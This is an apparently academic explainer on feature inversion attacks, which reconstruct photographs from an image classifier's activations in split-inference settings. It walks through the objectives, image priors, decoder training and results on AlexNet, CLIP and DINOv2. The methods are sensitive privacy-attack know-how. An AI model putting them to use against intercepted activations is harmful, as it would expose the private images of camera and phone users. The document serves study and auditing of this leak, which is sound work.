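# Feature inversion attacks on image classifiers: recovering images from a network's activations

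## What a classifier's activations are and who can see them

Feature inversion means recovering an image, exactly or approximately, from the numbers a neural network computes while processing it. An image classifier is a network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "flamingo" or "school bus". Each of its layers turns the numbers it receives into a new array of numbers, called the layer's activations for that picture. Papers also call activations features, intermediate representations or, in the privacy literature, smashed data. Feature inversion is an attack when someone who was supposed to see only the activations uses them to recover the picture.

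The two papers that founded the subject in its present form were studies of what a classifier keeps of an image and what it discards, not of attacks. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) used optimisation to search for an image whose activations match a given set. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015; conference version 2016) trained a second network to turn activations back into images. The same question became one of privacy when engineers began to run a network's first layers on a phone or camera and the rest on a server, because the server then receives the activations of images that were never sent to it.

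### One picture through AlexNet

The main experiments in both papers used near-identical copies of AlexNet, the classifier from *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012). AlexNet was trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes and has 60 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

A colour photograph of a flamingo, scaled to 227 by 227 pixels, consists of 154,587 numbers: a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel. The first layer, conv1, is a convolution. It has 96 filters, each a block of weights covering 11 by 11 pixels, and each filter moves across the photograph in steps of four pixels. At each position, the layer multiplies the pixels under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. The sum is large where the photograph resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain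 slant or a patch of pink. Each filter covers 55 by 55 positions, so conv1 outputs 290,400 numbers, nearly twice as many as the photograph contains.

Next, a rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Max-pooling then keeps only the largest value in each small window of the grid, which shrinks the grid from 55 by 55 to 27 by 27, and a normalisation step rescales the remaining values. Four more convolutional layers follow, each with a ReLU, but only two of them, conv2 and conv5, also have pooling. Their filters run over the previous layer's output instead of the pixels, so each number depends on a larger patch of the photograph than the numbers in the layer before.

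| Stage | Size of the output | Count of numbers | Patch behind each number (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 227 × 227 × 3 | 154,587 | 1 × 1 |
| conv1 | 55 × 55 × 96 | 290,400 | 11 × 11 |
| pool1 | 27 × 27 × 96 | 69,984 | 19 × 19 |
| conv2 | 27 × 27 × 256 | 186,624 | 51 × 51 |
| pool2 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 43,264 | 67 × 67 |
| conv3 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 64,896 | 99 × 99 |
| conv4 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 64,896 | 131 × 131 |
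| conv5 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 43,264 | 163 × 163 |
| pool5 | 6 × 6 × 256 | 9,216 | 195 × 195 |
| fc6 | 4,096 | 4,096 | whole photograph |
| fc7 | 4,096 | 4,096 | whole photograph |
| fc8 | 1,000 | 1,000 | whole photograph |

Up to pool5 the activations still form a grid, and the numbers in its top left corner correspond roughly to the top left of the photograph. The fully connected layers discard that layout. Each of the 4,096 outputs of fc6 is a weighted sum of all 9,216 numbers from pool5, fc7 combines those outputs in the same way, and fc8 produces one score per class. Softmax then converts the 1,000 scores into probabilities that add up to one, ideally with most of the total on "flamingo".

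(A warning about names: Dosovitskiy and Brox write CONV5 for the output after pooling, the 9,216 numbers listed here as pool5. Mahendran and Vedaldi number each step separately and arrive at twenty.)

### Why the activations do not settle the picture

A ReLU turns both −0.1 and −50 into zero. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each window and discards its exact position. The deep layers must also lose information, because every step in AlexNet is continuous and no continuous function can map 154,587 freely varying numbers to 1,000 without sending many different inputs to the same output. This argument doesn't apply to conv1, whose output is larger than the photograph. Training also encourages the network to discard information, because it rewards correct labels, and two flamingos that differ only in lighting or pose have the same label.

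Any image that produces a given set of activations is a pre-image of them. Mahendran and Vedaldi showed five visibly different reconstructions of one photograph, all made from the 1,000 numbers of fc8 and all practically equivalent to the classifier. The activations alone are therefore not enough to identify which pre-image is the original photograph.

Many pre-images do not look like photographs. When Mahendran and Vedaldi greatly weakened the part of their method that favours natural-looking images, the search still matched the activations very accurately, but the results barely resembled natural images. Inversion methods therefore need an image prior, which is whatever a method assumes or has learned about how natural images look. One of the simplest is total variation, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. Later priors are entire image generators. The use of a prior matters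 for privacy because a crisp detail in a reconstruction may come from the prior and have no counterpart in the original.

### Inversion before 2014

The optimisation approach dates to 1986, when Ronald Williams inverted a small network by backpropagation. In training, backpropagation carries the output error back through the layers to adjust the weights. Williams held the weights fixed and adjusted the input instead, until the network produced the desired output. Linden and Kindermann (1989), Lee and Kil (1994) and Lu and colleagues (1999) developed related methods. Christopher Bishop's 1995 textbook on neural networks describes another approach, training a second network as the inverse. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose not to use it because the inverse is usually not unique. None of the early optimisation methods used a natural image prior, and networks of AlexNet's size were not yet available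 to test them on.

Separate work inverted descriptors, the hand-designed image summaries that computer vision relied on before deep learning. Two common ones, SIFT and HOG, record the directions in which brightness changes within small regions and discard the absolute brightness. Weinzaepfel, Jégou and Pérez reconstructed images from SIFT in 2011, and Vondrick and colleagues did the same for HOG in 2013 with a tool named HOGgles. Neither descriptor can be inverted exactly, but both reveal much of the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi later compared the first modern method with HOGgles. Their method reduced the reconstruction error on HOG from 66% to 28%, but took about 60 seconds per image instead of two or three.

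### Split inference

Splitting a network between a device and a server is called split inference, or collaborative inference. In *Neurosurgeon*, Kang, Hauswald and colleagues (2017) timed AlexNet using a Jetson TK1, an NVIDIA board with tablet-class hardware, and a server with a Tesla K40 graphics processor, connected over Wi-Fi. Uploading a 152-kilobyte photograph took 95 milliseconds, and classifying it on the server took another 6. Running all of AlexNet on the board's graphics processor took 81 milliseconds. The fastest arrangement was to split the network between pool5 and fc6. The board ran the convolutional layers and sent the 9,216 activations of pool5 (about 37 kilobytes, at four bytes each) to the server, which ran the fully connected layers, of which fc6 alone accounts for 45% of the running time on the board. This halved the delay compared with uploading the photograph.

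The best place to split the network depends on the hardware and the connection. Over a slower LTE link, Kang and colleagues' scheduler kept all of AlexNet on the board. The scheduler optimises for speed or battery life, not for privacy.

Still, split inference has a reputation for protecting privacy. A clause of the 5G specifications, reproduced in itecspec's *6.40 AI/ML model transfer in 5GS*, describes the same division of labour and lists keeping the privacy-sensitive parts of the model on the device as one of its aims. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a camera that sends activations to a server for object detection. Much of the literature treats the image as safe because it never leaves the camera.

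The most obvious attacker is whoever runs the server. Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi (2026), in *Position Matters*, assume an "honest-but-curious" cloud, which carries out its share of the computation correctly but also tries to reconstruct the image from what it receives. An eavesdropper on the connection is in much the same position. If several devices each run part of the classifier, an attacker may collect the activations of more than one layer. *Predictive Rolling-Horizon Optimization for Commitment-Aware Model-Parallel Inference under Spatio-Temporal Edge Dynamics* (2026) covers this case, using a Raspberry Pi prototype and an attack that combines the activations of several consecutive layers.

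### What the attacker knows

Besides the activations, an attacker needs some information about the layers that produced them. *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge.

A white-box attacker knows the structure and weights of the device's layers, and so can calculate how a small change to any pixel would alter the activations. This level of access is plausible because many model owners simply download a published network and deploy it. Defenders can use the same access on their own systems, and *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) treats white-box inversion as an audit.

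A black-box attacker cannot see the weights but can submit images to the device's layers and record the resulting activations. In Perera and colleagues' version, the attacker does this once, in advance, without knowing the network's architecture or which layer the activations come from. The recorded pairs of images and activations are enough to train a model that reconstructs images from activations.

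In the remaining case, which He and colleagues call query-free, the attacker can neither see the first layers' weights nor submit images to them. The attacker has the server's half of the network and a set of images similar to the training data. With these, the attacker can train substitute first layers until the two halves together classify correctly, and then invert the substitute. The weakness of this method is that many different first halves could lead to correct labels, so the substitute may not compute the same activations as the device.

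Class-level model inversion and gradient inversion are different attacks with confusingly similar names. Class-level model inversion uses a trained model, rather than one picture's activations, to recover typical training images of a class, such as the face of a person the model can identify. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* models a whole distribution of private images for each class. Gradient inversion targets training. In federated learning, participants train a shared model on their own data and send in only gradients, the directions in which their data would shift the weights. The attacker looks for an image and label that would yield the same gradients. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses*, credit Fredrikson and colleagues with the first model inversion attack, in 2014, and use the term for attacks on outputs,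 gradients and intermediate activations. He and colleagues also have "model inversion" in their title, but their attack is feature inversion because it recovers an individual input from its activations.

### Measuring a reconstruction

Normalised error is the distance between the reconstruction and the original, divided by the average distance between two different images in the test set. An error of zero means a perfect reconstruction, and 100% means the reconstruction is no closer to the original than a different image would typically be. The two founding papers apply the formula to different things. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare activations, whereas Dosovitskiy and Brox compare the images themselves. Mahendran and Vedaldi's method for HOG has an error of 28% when measured on activations and 63% when measured on images. A poor likeness can have a very low activation error, because a different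 image can produce nearly the same activations as the original. Mahendran and Vedaldi report an error of 8.5% at fc8, yet their reconstruction of a flamingo from that layer shows several copies of the bird or its parts, at various positions and sizes.

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, looks only at pixels. It takes the mean squared difference between the two images (MSE) and puts it on a logarithmic scale in decibels:

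PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

where 255 is the largest value a pixel can have. Higher is closer. In a white-box attack on a small classifier of 32-by-32-pixel images, He and colleagues obtained 37.59 decibels from the first layer and 13.38 from the last convolutional layer. That corresponds to a typical error of about 3 brightness steps out of 255 in the good case and about 55 in the bad one.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure, and is closer to how a person would judge similarity. Identical images score 1. The same two reconstructions scored 0.996 and 0.16, and He and colleagues chose to count anything under 0.3 as unrecognisable. By that standard, the attacker's level of access makes a large difference. From the fourth convolutional layer, a white-box attacker and a black-box attacker with suitable training images both reached about 0.69,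 while the best query-free attempt reached 0.27.

PSNR penalizes blur too little, because a blurry average of all plausible pictures is never very far off at any one pixel. LPIPS, a learned measure of perceptual difference, addresses this by passing both images through a pretrained network and comparing their activations, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. A lower score means the images are more alike, and zero means no difference. Perera and colleagues compared several methods on activations from ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network. Baselines that return blurry images had an LPIPS of about 0.65, and FIA-Flow, which generates the missing detail, had 0.20, although their PSNR differed by only one decibel.

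FID, the Fréchet inception distance, measures the statistical distance between a large set of reconstructions and a large set of real photographs, using activations that a standard network computes for both. Images with an FID in the single digits usually look real, and those with an FID above a hundred are usually plainly blurred or broken, but the figure changes with the number of images and is only comparable within one experiment. Because FID does not compare each reconstruction with its original, high-quality photographs of entirely different scenes could have a very good FID. A low value is therefore evidence that the reconstructions are realistic, but not that anything private has leaked.

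## Searching for an image whose activations match

Mahendran and Vedaldi's search starts with an image of random noise, passes it through the classifier up to the chosen layer and compares the resulting activations with the target activations. It then changes every pixel slightly, in whichever direction brings the two sets of activations closer, and repeats. After a few hundred rounds the activations nearly match, and the noise has turned into a picture. The search uses only the original photograph's activations and some general assumptions about images.

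### The objective

Let Φ(x) stand for the activations that an image x produces at the chosen layer, and Φ₀ for the target activations. The search tries to find the image with the lowest value of

E(x) = ‖Φ(σx) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ_α R_α(x) + λ_V R_V(x)

The first term is the squared distance between the image's activations and the target, divided by the squared length of the target. The division gives the term a similar scale at every layer, with 0 for a perfect match and 1 for an image whose activations are all zero. The other two terms make up the image prior.

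R_α is the alpha-norm:

R_α(x) = Σ |xᵢ|^α, with α = 6

The penalty raises each pixel's difference from the mean to the sixth power and adds up the results. Doubling a pixel's difference multiplies its contribution by 64, so the penalty is small for ordinary pixels and very large for extreme ones. This keeps the brightness within a normal range.

R_V is total variation with an adjustable exponent β:

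R_V(x) = Σ [(x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})²]^(β/2)

Here i is the row and j is the column. The formula compares each pixel with its neighbours to the right and below. A colour image has a separate sum for each of its three colour channels. The penalty is zero for a uniform image and large for noise.

The remaining symbols set the balance between the terms. Mahendran and Vedaldi scaled the problem so that x has a length of about 1. The factor σ, the average length of real training images, then brings x back to the brightness range for which training has tuned the first layers. They suggest choosing λ_α so that the alpha penalty comes to about 1 when most pixels are at the edge of the normal range, B, which is 128 in most networks:

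λ_α ≈ σ^α / (H · W · B^α)

where H and W are the height and width of the image. The rule for λ_V is the same with β in place of α and a small fraction of B, such as 1%, in place of B, because neighbouring pixels usually differ by much less than the full range. These rules only give reasonable starting values. In the AlexNet experiments, Mahendran and Vedaldi fixed λ_α at 2.16 × 10⁸ and tried three values of λ_V: 0.5, 5 and 50. (The first number is so large because the pixels of an image of length 1 are tiny, and their sixth powers far tinier.)

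Lowering E requires its gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel. Backpropagation supplies the gradient, as in Williams's method of 1986. Each round then makes two updates:

μₜ₊₁ = m · μₜ − ηₜ ∇E(xₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + μₜ

The learning rate η sets the step size. The momentum μ is a running total of past gradients, with each gradient's weight multiplied by m = 0.9 every round. If the gradient for a pixel keeps pointing the same way, the steps grow to as much as ten times their initial size. If it keeps reversing, the successive gradients largely cancel out. Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the learning rate constant for a few hundred rounds, then cut it tenfold and continued until the search converged. Since E is not convex, the search may stop at a local minimum, and different starting noise can lead to different pictures.

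### Why the exponent is 2

Standard total variation has β = 1, but Mahendran and Vedaldi used β = 2. If a row of pixels rises from 0 to 1 in a single jump, the penalty is 1 under either exponent. Splitting the rise into two steps of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 at β = 1, but only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 at β = 2. With ten steps of 0.1, the penalty is still 1 at β = 1 but falls to 0.1 at β = 2. So β = 1 penalizes a sharp edge no more than a gradual one, while β = 2 always penalizes the sharp edge more, which blurs edges in the recovered image.

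The blur is a side effect of removing spikes, isolated pixels that are much brighter or darker than their surroundings. Because of conv1's four-pixel steps and the pooling, the activations fix the image more tightly at some points than between them, where the penalty has more influence. Suppose the activations require one pixel to be 1 in an area of zeros. Under the formula above, the penalty for this lone pixel is 3.41 at β = 1 and 4 at β = 2. Softening the spike by raising its four nearest neighbours to 0.25 increases the penalty to 4.70 at β = 1 but reduces it to 3 at β = 2.

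Mahendran and Vedaldi saw both effects when they inverted an early layer. With β = 1 the reconstruction had spikes at the sampled points, and with β = 2 the spikes were gone but the image looked washed out. Exponents below 1 better match the statistics of real photographs, which have many flat areas and a few abrupt edges, but they make the spikes worse.

### What the search recovered from AlexNet

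Mahendran and Vedaldi ran the search on 100 validation images from ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train AlexNet. The network had not been trained on these 100 images. They inverted all twenty steps of the network at each of the three weights for total variation. The table gives the average normalised error in the activations for the main layers, as a percentage, with the weight they judged best for each layer in bold.

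| Layer | λ_V = 0.5 | λ_V = 5 | λ_V = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | **10.0** | 20.2 | 40.8 |
| pool1 | **21.9** | 30.3 | 54.1 |
| conv2 | **12.4** | 20.0 | 39.7 |
| pool2 | 15.5 | **18.2** | 32.7 |
| conv3 | 14.5 | **14.4** | 25.6 |
| conv4 | 14.9 | **13.3** | 23.3 |
| conv5 | 12.6 | 15.4 | **25.7** |
| pool5 | 16.6 | 15.5 | **19.0** |
| fc6 | 12.4 | 14.2 | **18.6** |
| fc7 | 12.8 | 15.4 | **17.1** |
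| fc8 | 5.3 | 5.9 | **8.5** |

At the chosen weights, the error exceeded 20% at only four of the twenty steps and was lowest at the last layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that a deep network was not considerably harder to invert than HOG, a hand-designed descriptor, although they had expected it to be.

The reconstructed images follow a different pattern from the errors. Reconstructions from the first few layers are almost copies of the photograph. Those from the later convolutional layers grow fuzzier with depth but are still recognisably the same photograph. From fc6 onwards, the search returns parts that resemble those in the original but differ in number, place and size. Even these layers preserve some information about the particular image. Reconstructions of an abstract pattern that belongs to none of the 1,000 classes kept some of its distinctive features at every layer.

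The search can also partially reconstruct an image from only part of a layer's output. Using the central 5-by-5 block of a convolutional layer's grid, it recovered the middle of the photograph. In some layers, the recovered area was much smaller than the region that could in theory affect those activations. AlexNet's first layers consist of two groups of filters that work independently. The search recovered mostly blurred colour from one group and mostly fine detail in brightness from the other.

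In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) added a hard limit on pixel brightness and jitter to the method. Jitter shifts the image by a few random pixels before each round, which compensates for the coarse sampling of the early layers and usually makes the result crisper. They also tested VGG-VD, a deeper classifier, and reconstructed the same image four times from each of several layers. A spoonbill's legs were in slightly different positions in each reconstruction from one of the later convolutional layers. Reconstructions of an abstract painting kept its overall texture, but the corners, edges and colours of its patches varied. A monkey's eye was about 20% too large when reconstructed from fc7.

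Mahendran and Vedaldi tested whether such differences arose because the search sometimes failed. They ran it on 24 photographs, starting from 24 different noise images for each. Except at the strongest setting of the prior, the error varied by only about two percentage points between starts, so the differing pictures matched about equally well. With a suitable prior, AlexNet also gave more than 80% of the reconstructions from most layers the same label as the original photograph, including odd-looking ones from the deepest layers.

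### Why a close match can be a poor likeness

A search can match the activations exactly and still recover the wrong image. Suppose a toy layer has a single output, the sum of two neighbouring pixels, and the target is 1. The pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all match exactly, so the activation contains no information about which pixel was brighter. If the search starts from the noise values 0.9 and −0.6, without any prior, the initial sum is 0.3. The gradient is the same for both pixels, so the search raises each by 0.35 and stops at 1.25 and −0.25. The error is then zero, but the difference between the pixels is still 1.5, as it was in the noise. A smoothness penalty would shrink that difference and bring both pixels close to 0.5, which looks more natural but is wrong if the original was (1, 0).

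The same happens on a large scale at fc8, where 1,000 activations depend on 154,587 pixel values. To a first approximation, the pixels of any image can change in at least 153,587 independent directions without changing these activations. The first term of the objective is flat in those directions, so only the prior determines what the search does in them. Training also leaves the scores insensitive to much of what a viewer would notice, such as the bird's position.

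With a weaker prior, the search can match the activations more closely, but the recovered image looks less like the original. At fc8, the average error falls from 8.5% at the largest total-variation weight to 5.3% at the smallest. With a weaker prior, much of the starting noise also stays in the image, and the search may add patterns that don't occur in photographs. AlexNet was trained only on photographs, so nothing in its training prevented such images from getting the same scores as a photograph of a flamingo.

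For this reason, Mahendran and Vedaldi chose the weights partly by eye instead of just taking those that gave the lowest error. In the 2016 paper, they also asked 13 people unfamiliar with the research to compare reconstructions made with no prior, a weak prior and a strong prior, and to pick the image whose content was easier to understand. At all four layers tested, some prior was better than none, and a strong prior was clearly best for the deepest layer. An attacker could set the weight the same way, because judging whether a picture makes sense doesn't require the original.

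### An untrained network as the prior

Total variation only compares adjacent pixels, so it doesn't capture long edges, repeated textures or how detail is organised at different scales. *Deep Image Prior* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2017) replaced it with the structure of an untrained neural network.

Their search leaves the pixels alone and adjusts the weights of a second network, f, which generates the image. The network's input z is a block of random numbers that stays the same throughout, and its weights θ start at random values. The search then minimises

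‖Φ(f_θ(z)) − Φ₀‖²

over θ, and the reconstruction is whatever image f produces at the end. The gradient passes back through the classifier to the image, as before, and from there through f to its weights. In Ulyanov and colleagues' default version, f is a convolutional network with about two million weights that first shrinks its input and then enlarges it again.

A network of that size can reproduce almost any picture, including pure noise, so it restricts the image only by affecting which pictures the search reaches first. Ulyanov and colleagues fitted the network directly to four targets: a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the photograph with its pixels shuffled, and white noise. It fitted the first two much faster than the others. One likely reason is that a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so a pattern it has formed in one place is easy to repeat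 elsewhere, whereas noise has no patterns to repeat.

The prior therefore depends on stopping the optimization early enough. When Ulyanov and colleagues used the method to clean up a heavily compressed picture, the result was good after 2,400 iterations, but by 50,000 the network had also reproduced the compression damage.

Ulyanov and colleagues compared their AlexNet reconstructions from conv1 to fc8 with those of the total variation method and of Dosovitskiy and Brox's trained network. Their untrained prior gave much clearer images than total variation, especially at fc6 and fc7, where total variation left mostly noise but their images were often still interpretable. They also found their images more informative than those of the trained network, which tended towards an average. They compared the images by eye and gave no error figures.

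An untrained prior also makes the reconstruction better evidence of what the activations contain. It has not learned what faces or birds look like, so it cannot add them, and a recognisable object in the reconstruction must have come from the activations. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) chose an untrained prior over pretrained image generators for this reason in *Readout Representation*.

### How much the untrained prior helps

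In *DRAG*, Lei, Chen and Chen (2025) tested two white-box attacks on the same 30 images. The first, from He and colleagues, is Mahendran and Vedaldi's search with total variation as the prior and a blank starting image instead of noise. The second, which Lei, Chen and Chen credit to Singh and colleagues (2021), adds the deep image prior.

The main targets were CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels. The versions in the table are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process one vector, called a token, for each patch. The table gives LPIPS scores, where a lower score means the recovered image is closer to the original.

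| Layer | CLIP, total variation | CLIP, deep image prior | DINOv2, total variation | DINOv2, deep image prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 | 0.024 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.091 | 0.021 | 0.164 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.261 | 0.078 | 0.256 | 0.168 |
| 9 | 0.513 | 0.214 | 0.437 | 0.384 |
| 12 | 0.590 | 0.602 | 0.568 | 0.619 |

On CLIP, the deep image prior did far better than the other attack up to layer 6 and clearly better at layer 9. At layer 12, the last, both attacks failed on both networks. The activations there still contained much of the picture, since the same kind of search reached 0.19 on CLIP with a pretrained diffusion model as its prior. On a convolutional version of CLIP, the deep image prior remained better through the last block, where it scored 0.34 and the other attack scored 0.50.

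The attack with the deep image prior also used a smaller learning rate and a much lower weight for total variation, which it kept as a secondary penalty. The prior may therefore not account for all of the improvement in the table. Both attacks needed an additional penalty on brightness jumps at patch borders, because directly optimising an image for a vision transformer often leaves visible seams between the patches.

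Onoo and colleagues had less success with CLIP. The deep image prior was unstable on CLIP's activations and often produced an image of a single uniform colour, whichever layer they inverted. Lei and colleagues' good results from CLIP's early layers suggest that the set-up caused these failures, not the activations. Compared with Lei and colleagues, Onoo and colleagues used somewhat different versions of CLIP, a learning rate a hundred times lower and half as many rounds. They also minimised the squared difference between activations, whereas Lei and colleagues compared only the direction of each token's vector and ignored its length. It is unclear which of these differences mattered, but a failed search is weak evidence that the activations are safe.

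Onoo and colleagues also tested whether the recovery depended mostly on the prior. They added noise to the activations of VGG19, a convolutional classifier, and measured how far they could move the activations before the search no longer recovered the photograph accurately. On a scale where 0 means unchanged and 1 means uncorrelated with the original activations, the limit was 0.81 for the first convolutional layer, 0.73 for the fifth, and 0.11 in the deepest group of convolutional layers. When they left out the classifier and applied the deep image prior to noisy pixels, the limit was only 0.32. Most of the tolerance in the early layers must therefore come from redundancy in the activations themselves.

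### The self-guided version

An attacker must stop the search at the right moment but has no original to check progress against. Liang, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Deep Image Prior and Exploiting Self-Guidance for Image Reconstruction*, studied this problem in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), where scans are reconstructed from incomplete measurements. They showed that when the measurements are linear and free of noise, a search that runs to the end typically matches all of them and errs only in what they do not determine, as with the toy layer above. The error can be much lower partway through the search, before it rises again.

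Liang and colleagues' self-guided version of the deep image prior adjusts the generating network's input z as well as its weights. In every round it adds fresh random noise to z, averages the resulting images, and penalises any difference between that average and z. This pushes the network to remove noise, while z gradually turns from a rough first estimate into a detailed picture that guides the rest of the search. On 25 brain scans with a quarter of the measurements, PSNR rose from 30.7 decibels with the ordinary deep image prior to 34.1, slightly above the 33.7 of a network trained on 3,000 images. The quality also stayed almost constant when the search continued. They tested the method on MRI and on filling in missing parts of pictures, but not on a classifier's activations, where the measurements are not linear.

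### What a search costs

Every version of the search needs the gradient of the activations with respect to the pixels, which makes it a white-box method. An attacker who could only submit images would have to estimate the gradient. The simplest way is to change one value at a time, which takes more than 154,000 submissions for a single step on an AlexNet-sized photograph. But the search needs no training images or preparation, and the same procedure works for any layer of any network with known weights. Mahendran and Vedaldi also applied it to HOG and SIFT after rewriting them as convolutional networks.

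The second drawback is time, because every image needs its own search. With 300 to 350 rounds on an ordinary processor, the 2016 version of Mahendran and Vedaldi's method took from a few seconds for shallow layers to a few minutes for deep ones. A graphics processor was at least ten times faster. The deep image prior took several minutes per image on a graphics processor, because each round also runs the generating network and updates its weights.

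Attacks on newer networks often run for longer. Lei and colleagues ran both attacks for 20,000 rounds. At the last layer of CLIP, the attack with total variation took 6 minutes 42 seconds, and the attack with the deep image prior took 24 minutes 20 seconds. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026), a study that reconstructs what people saw from recordings of their brain activity, used only 2,500 rounds without a prior and 3,000 with the deep image prior.

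Such search times are no obstacle to recovering one photograph, but they are a serious obstacle to watching a camera. At one frame per second, the camera would send about 400 more frames during the faster of Lei and colleagues' two searches. A trained inverse avoids repeating the search for each image, as Perera and colleagues point out, and it can also work without the network's weights.

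## Training a network to turn activations back into images

Dosovitskiy and Brox ran a large collection of photographs through AlexNet, recorded the activations, and trained a second network to reconstruct each photograph from its activations. Such a network is called a trained inverse, or decoder. Training is slow, but afterwards the decoder turns the activations of a new photograph into an image in a single pass, without further optimisation.

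### From 1,000 class scores to a picture

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet. The task is hardest for the fc8 decoder, which must produce a 128 × 128 pixel colour image from 1,000 class scores that have no spatial layout.

| Step | Size of the output | Count of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from fc8 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Three fully connected layers | 4,096 each | 4,096 |
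| Rearrangement into a grid | 4 × 4 × 256 | 4,096 |
| Up-convolution 1 | 8 × 8 × 256 | 16,384 |
| Up-convolution 2 | 16 × 16 × 128 | 32,768 |
| Up-convolution 3 | 32 × 32 × 64 | 65,536 |
| Up-convolution 4 | 64 × 64 × 32 | 131,072 |
| Up-convolution 5 | 128 × 128 × 3 | 49,152 |

The fully connected layers produce a rough layout of the image. Every output of the first layer depends on all 1,000 scores, and the 4,096 outputs of the third layer form a grid of 16 cells with 256 numbers each. Each cell corresponds to a 32-by-32-pixel area of the finished image.

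The up-convolutional layers then enlarge the grid. Each layer first replaces every number with a 2 by 2 block that has the original number in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, which doubles the grid's height and width. A convolution with 5 by 5 filters then fills in the zeros by replacing every number with a weighted sum of its surroundings. After each layer, a leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.2 instead of setting them to zero. The decoder has about 40 million weights, more than 90% of them in the fully connected layers.

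The decoder for pool5 needs no fully connected layers because its input is already a 6 by 6 grid. It uses three ordinary convolutions and five up-convolutions to produce an image of 192 by 192 pixels.

Training uses the photographs on which AlexNet itself was trained. If f is the decoder, w its weights and Φ(xᵢ) the activations of photograph xᵢ, training looks for the weights that minimise

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − f(Φ(xᵢ), w)‖²

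AlexNet's weights stay fixed during training. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained on the photographs in batches of 64, with 15 passes through the collection for the shallower decoders and up to 60 for the deeper ones.

This formula compares pixels and has no term for an image prior, unlike the objective of Mahendran and Vedaldi's search. The decoder still acquires a prior because it learns from more than a million photographs which images tend to go with which activations.

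### Why the best output is an average

Suppose that exactly two photographs produce a certain set of activations, that both are equally likely, and that one pixel is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The decoder receives the same input in both cases, so it must return the same value c in both. Its expected squared error at that pixel is

½c² + ½(1 − c)² = (c − ½)² + ¼

The expected error is lowest at c = ½, where it equals 0.25. Choosing 0 or 1 would be exactly right half the time, but would raise the expected error to 0.5. Training therefore pushes the decoder towards a grey that appears in neither photograph. If the second photograph were three times as likely as the first, the best value would be 0.75.

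The same holds for whole images and any number of candidates. Let m be the average of all images with activations φ, weighted by how likely each one is. For any output c,

E[‖x − c‖² | φ] = E[‖x − m‖² | φ] + ‖m − c‖²

The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average average to zero. The first term on the right, the spread of the candidates around their average, does not depend on the decoder. The second term is zero only when c = m. Dosovitskiy and Brox call m the expected pre-image.

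So a perfectly trained decoder returns a sharp edge where all the candidate images have that edge in the same place, and a blur where they differ. Dosovitskiy and Brox used the amount of blur as a measure of how much variation a layer ignores. The blur also helps in judging a leak, because it marks the parts of the picture that the activations do not determine and that a sharper method would have to guess.

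The average of several pre-images need not be a pre-image itself, since a blurred photograph can produce different activations from a sharp one. Dosovitskiy and Brox's follow-up paper, *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), measured this effect for a decoder trained on squared pixel error alone. Its reconstructions from fc6 had a normalised error of 46% in the pixels and 79% in the activations. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search had errors of 80% in the pixels and 19% in the activations.

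Pixel error is also a poor guide to what a viewer would recognise. The follow-up paper gives the example of black and white zebra stripes. A reconstruction with the correct stripes shifted by the width of one stripe gets every pixel wrong, while a uniform grey rectangle has half that error. For the same reason, averaged images score well on PSNR. When Perera and colleagues tested variants of their generative method, the one that started from the predicted average alone had the highest PSNR and the worst result on all four other measures.

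### What the decoders recovered from AlexNet

Dosovitskiy and Brox tested their decoders on ImageNet validation photographs. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers look very similar to the originals but gradually lose fine detail as the layers get deeper. The quality drops visibly between pool5 and fc6. Reconstructions from fc7 and fc8 are blurred but still have the right colours, with the large objects in roughly the right places.

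The decoders' results show that AlexNet's deepest layers preserve some information about colour and position. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search produces sharper reconstructions from these layers but gets the colours and positions wrong, which could easily be mistaken for a sign that AlexNet discards both. The search stops at any image with matching activations, whereas a decoder uses weaker evidence. If a pattern of scores occurs more often with a bright object on the left than on the right, the decoder's average image will be brighter on the left.

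The follow-up paper gives the errors for both methods, as percentages:

| Layer | Decoder, error in pixels | Search, error in pixels | Search, error in activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool5 | 35 | 71 | 19 |
| fc6 | 51 | 80 | 19 |
| fc7 | 56 | 82 | 16 |
| fc8 | 58 | 84 | 9 |

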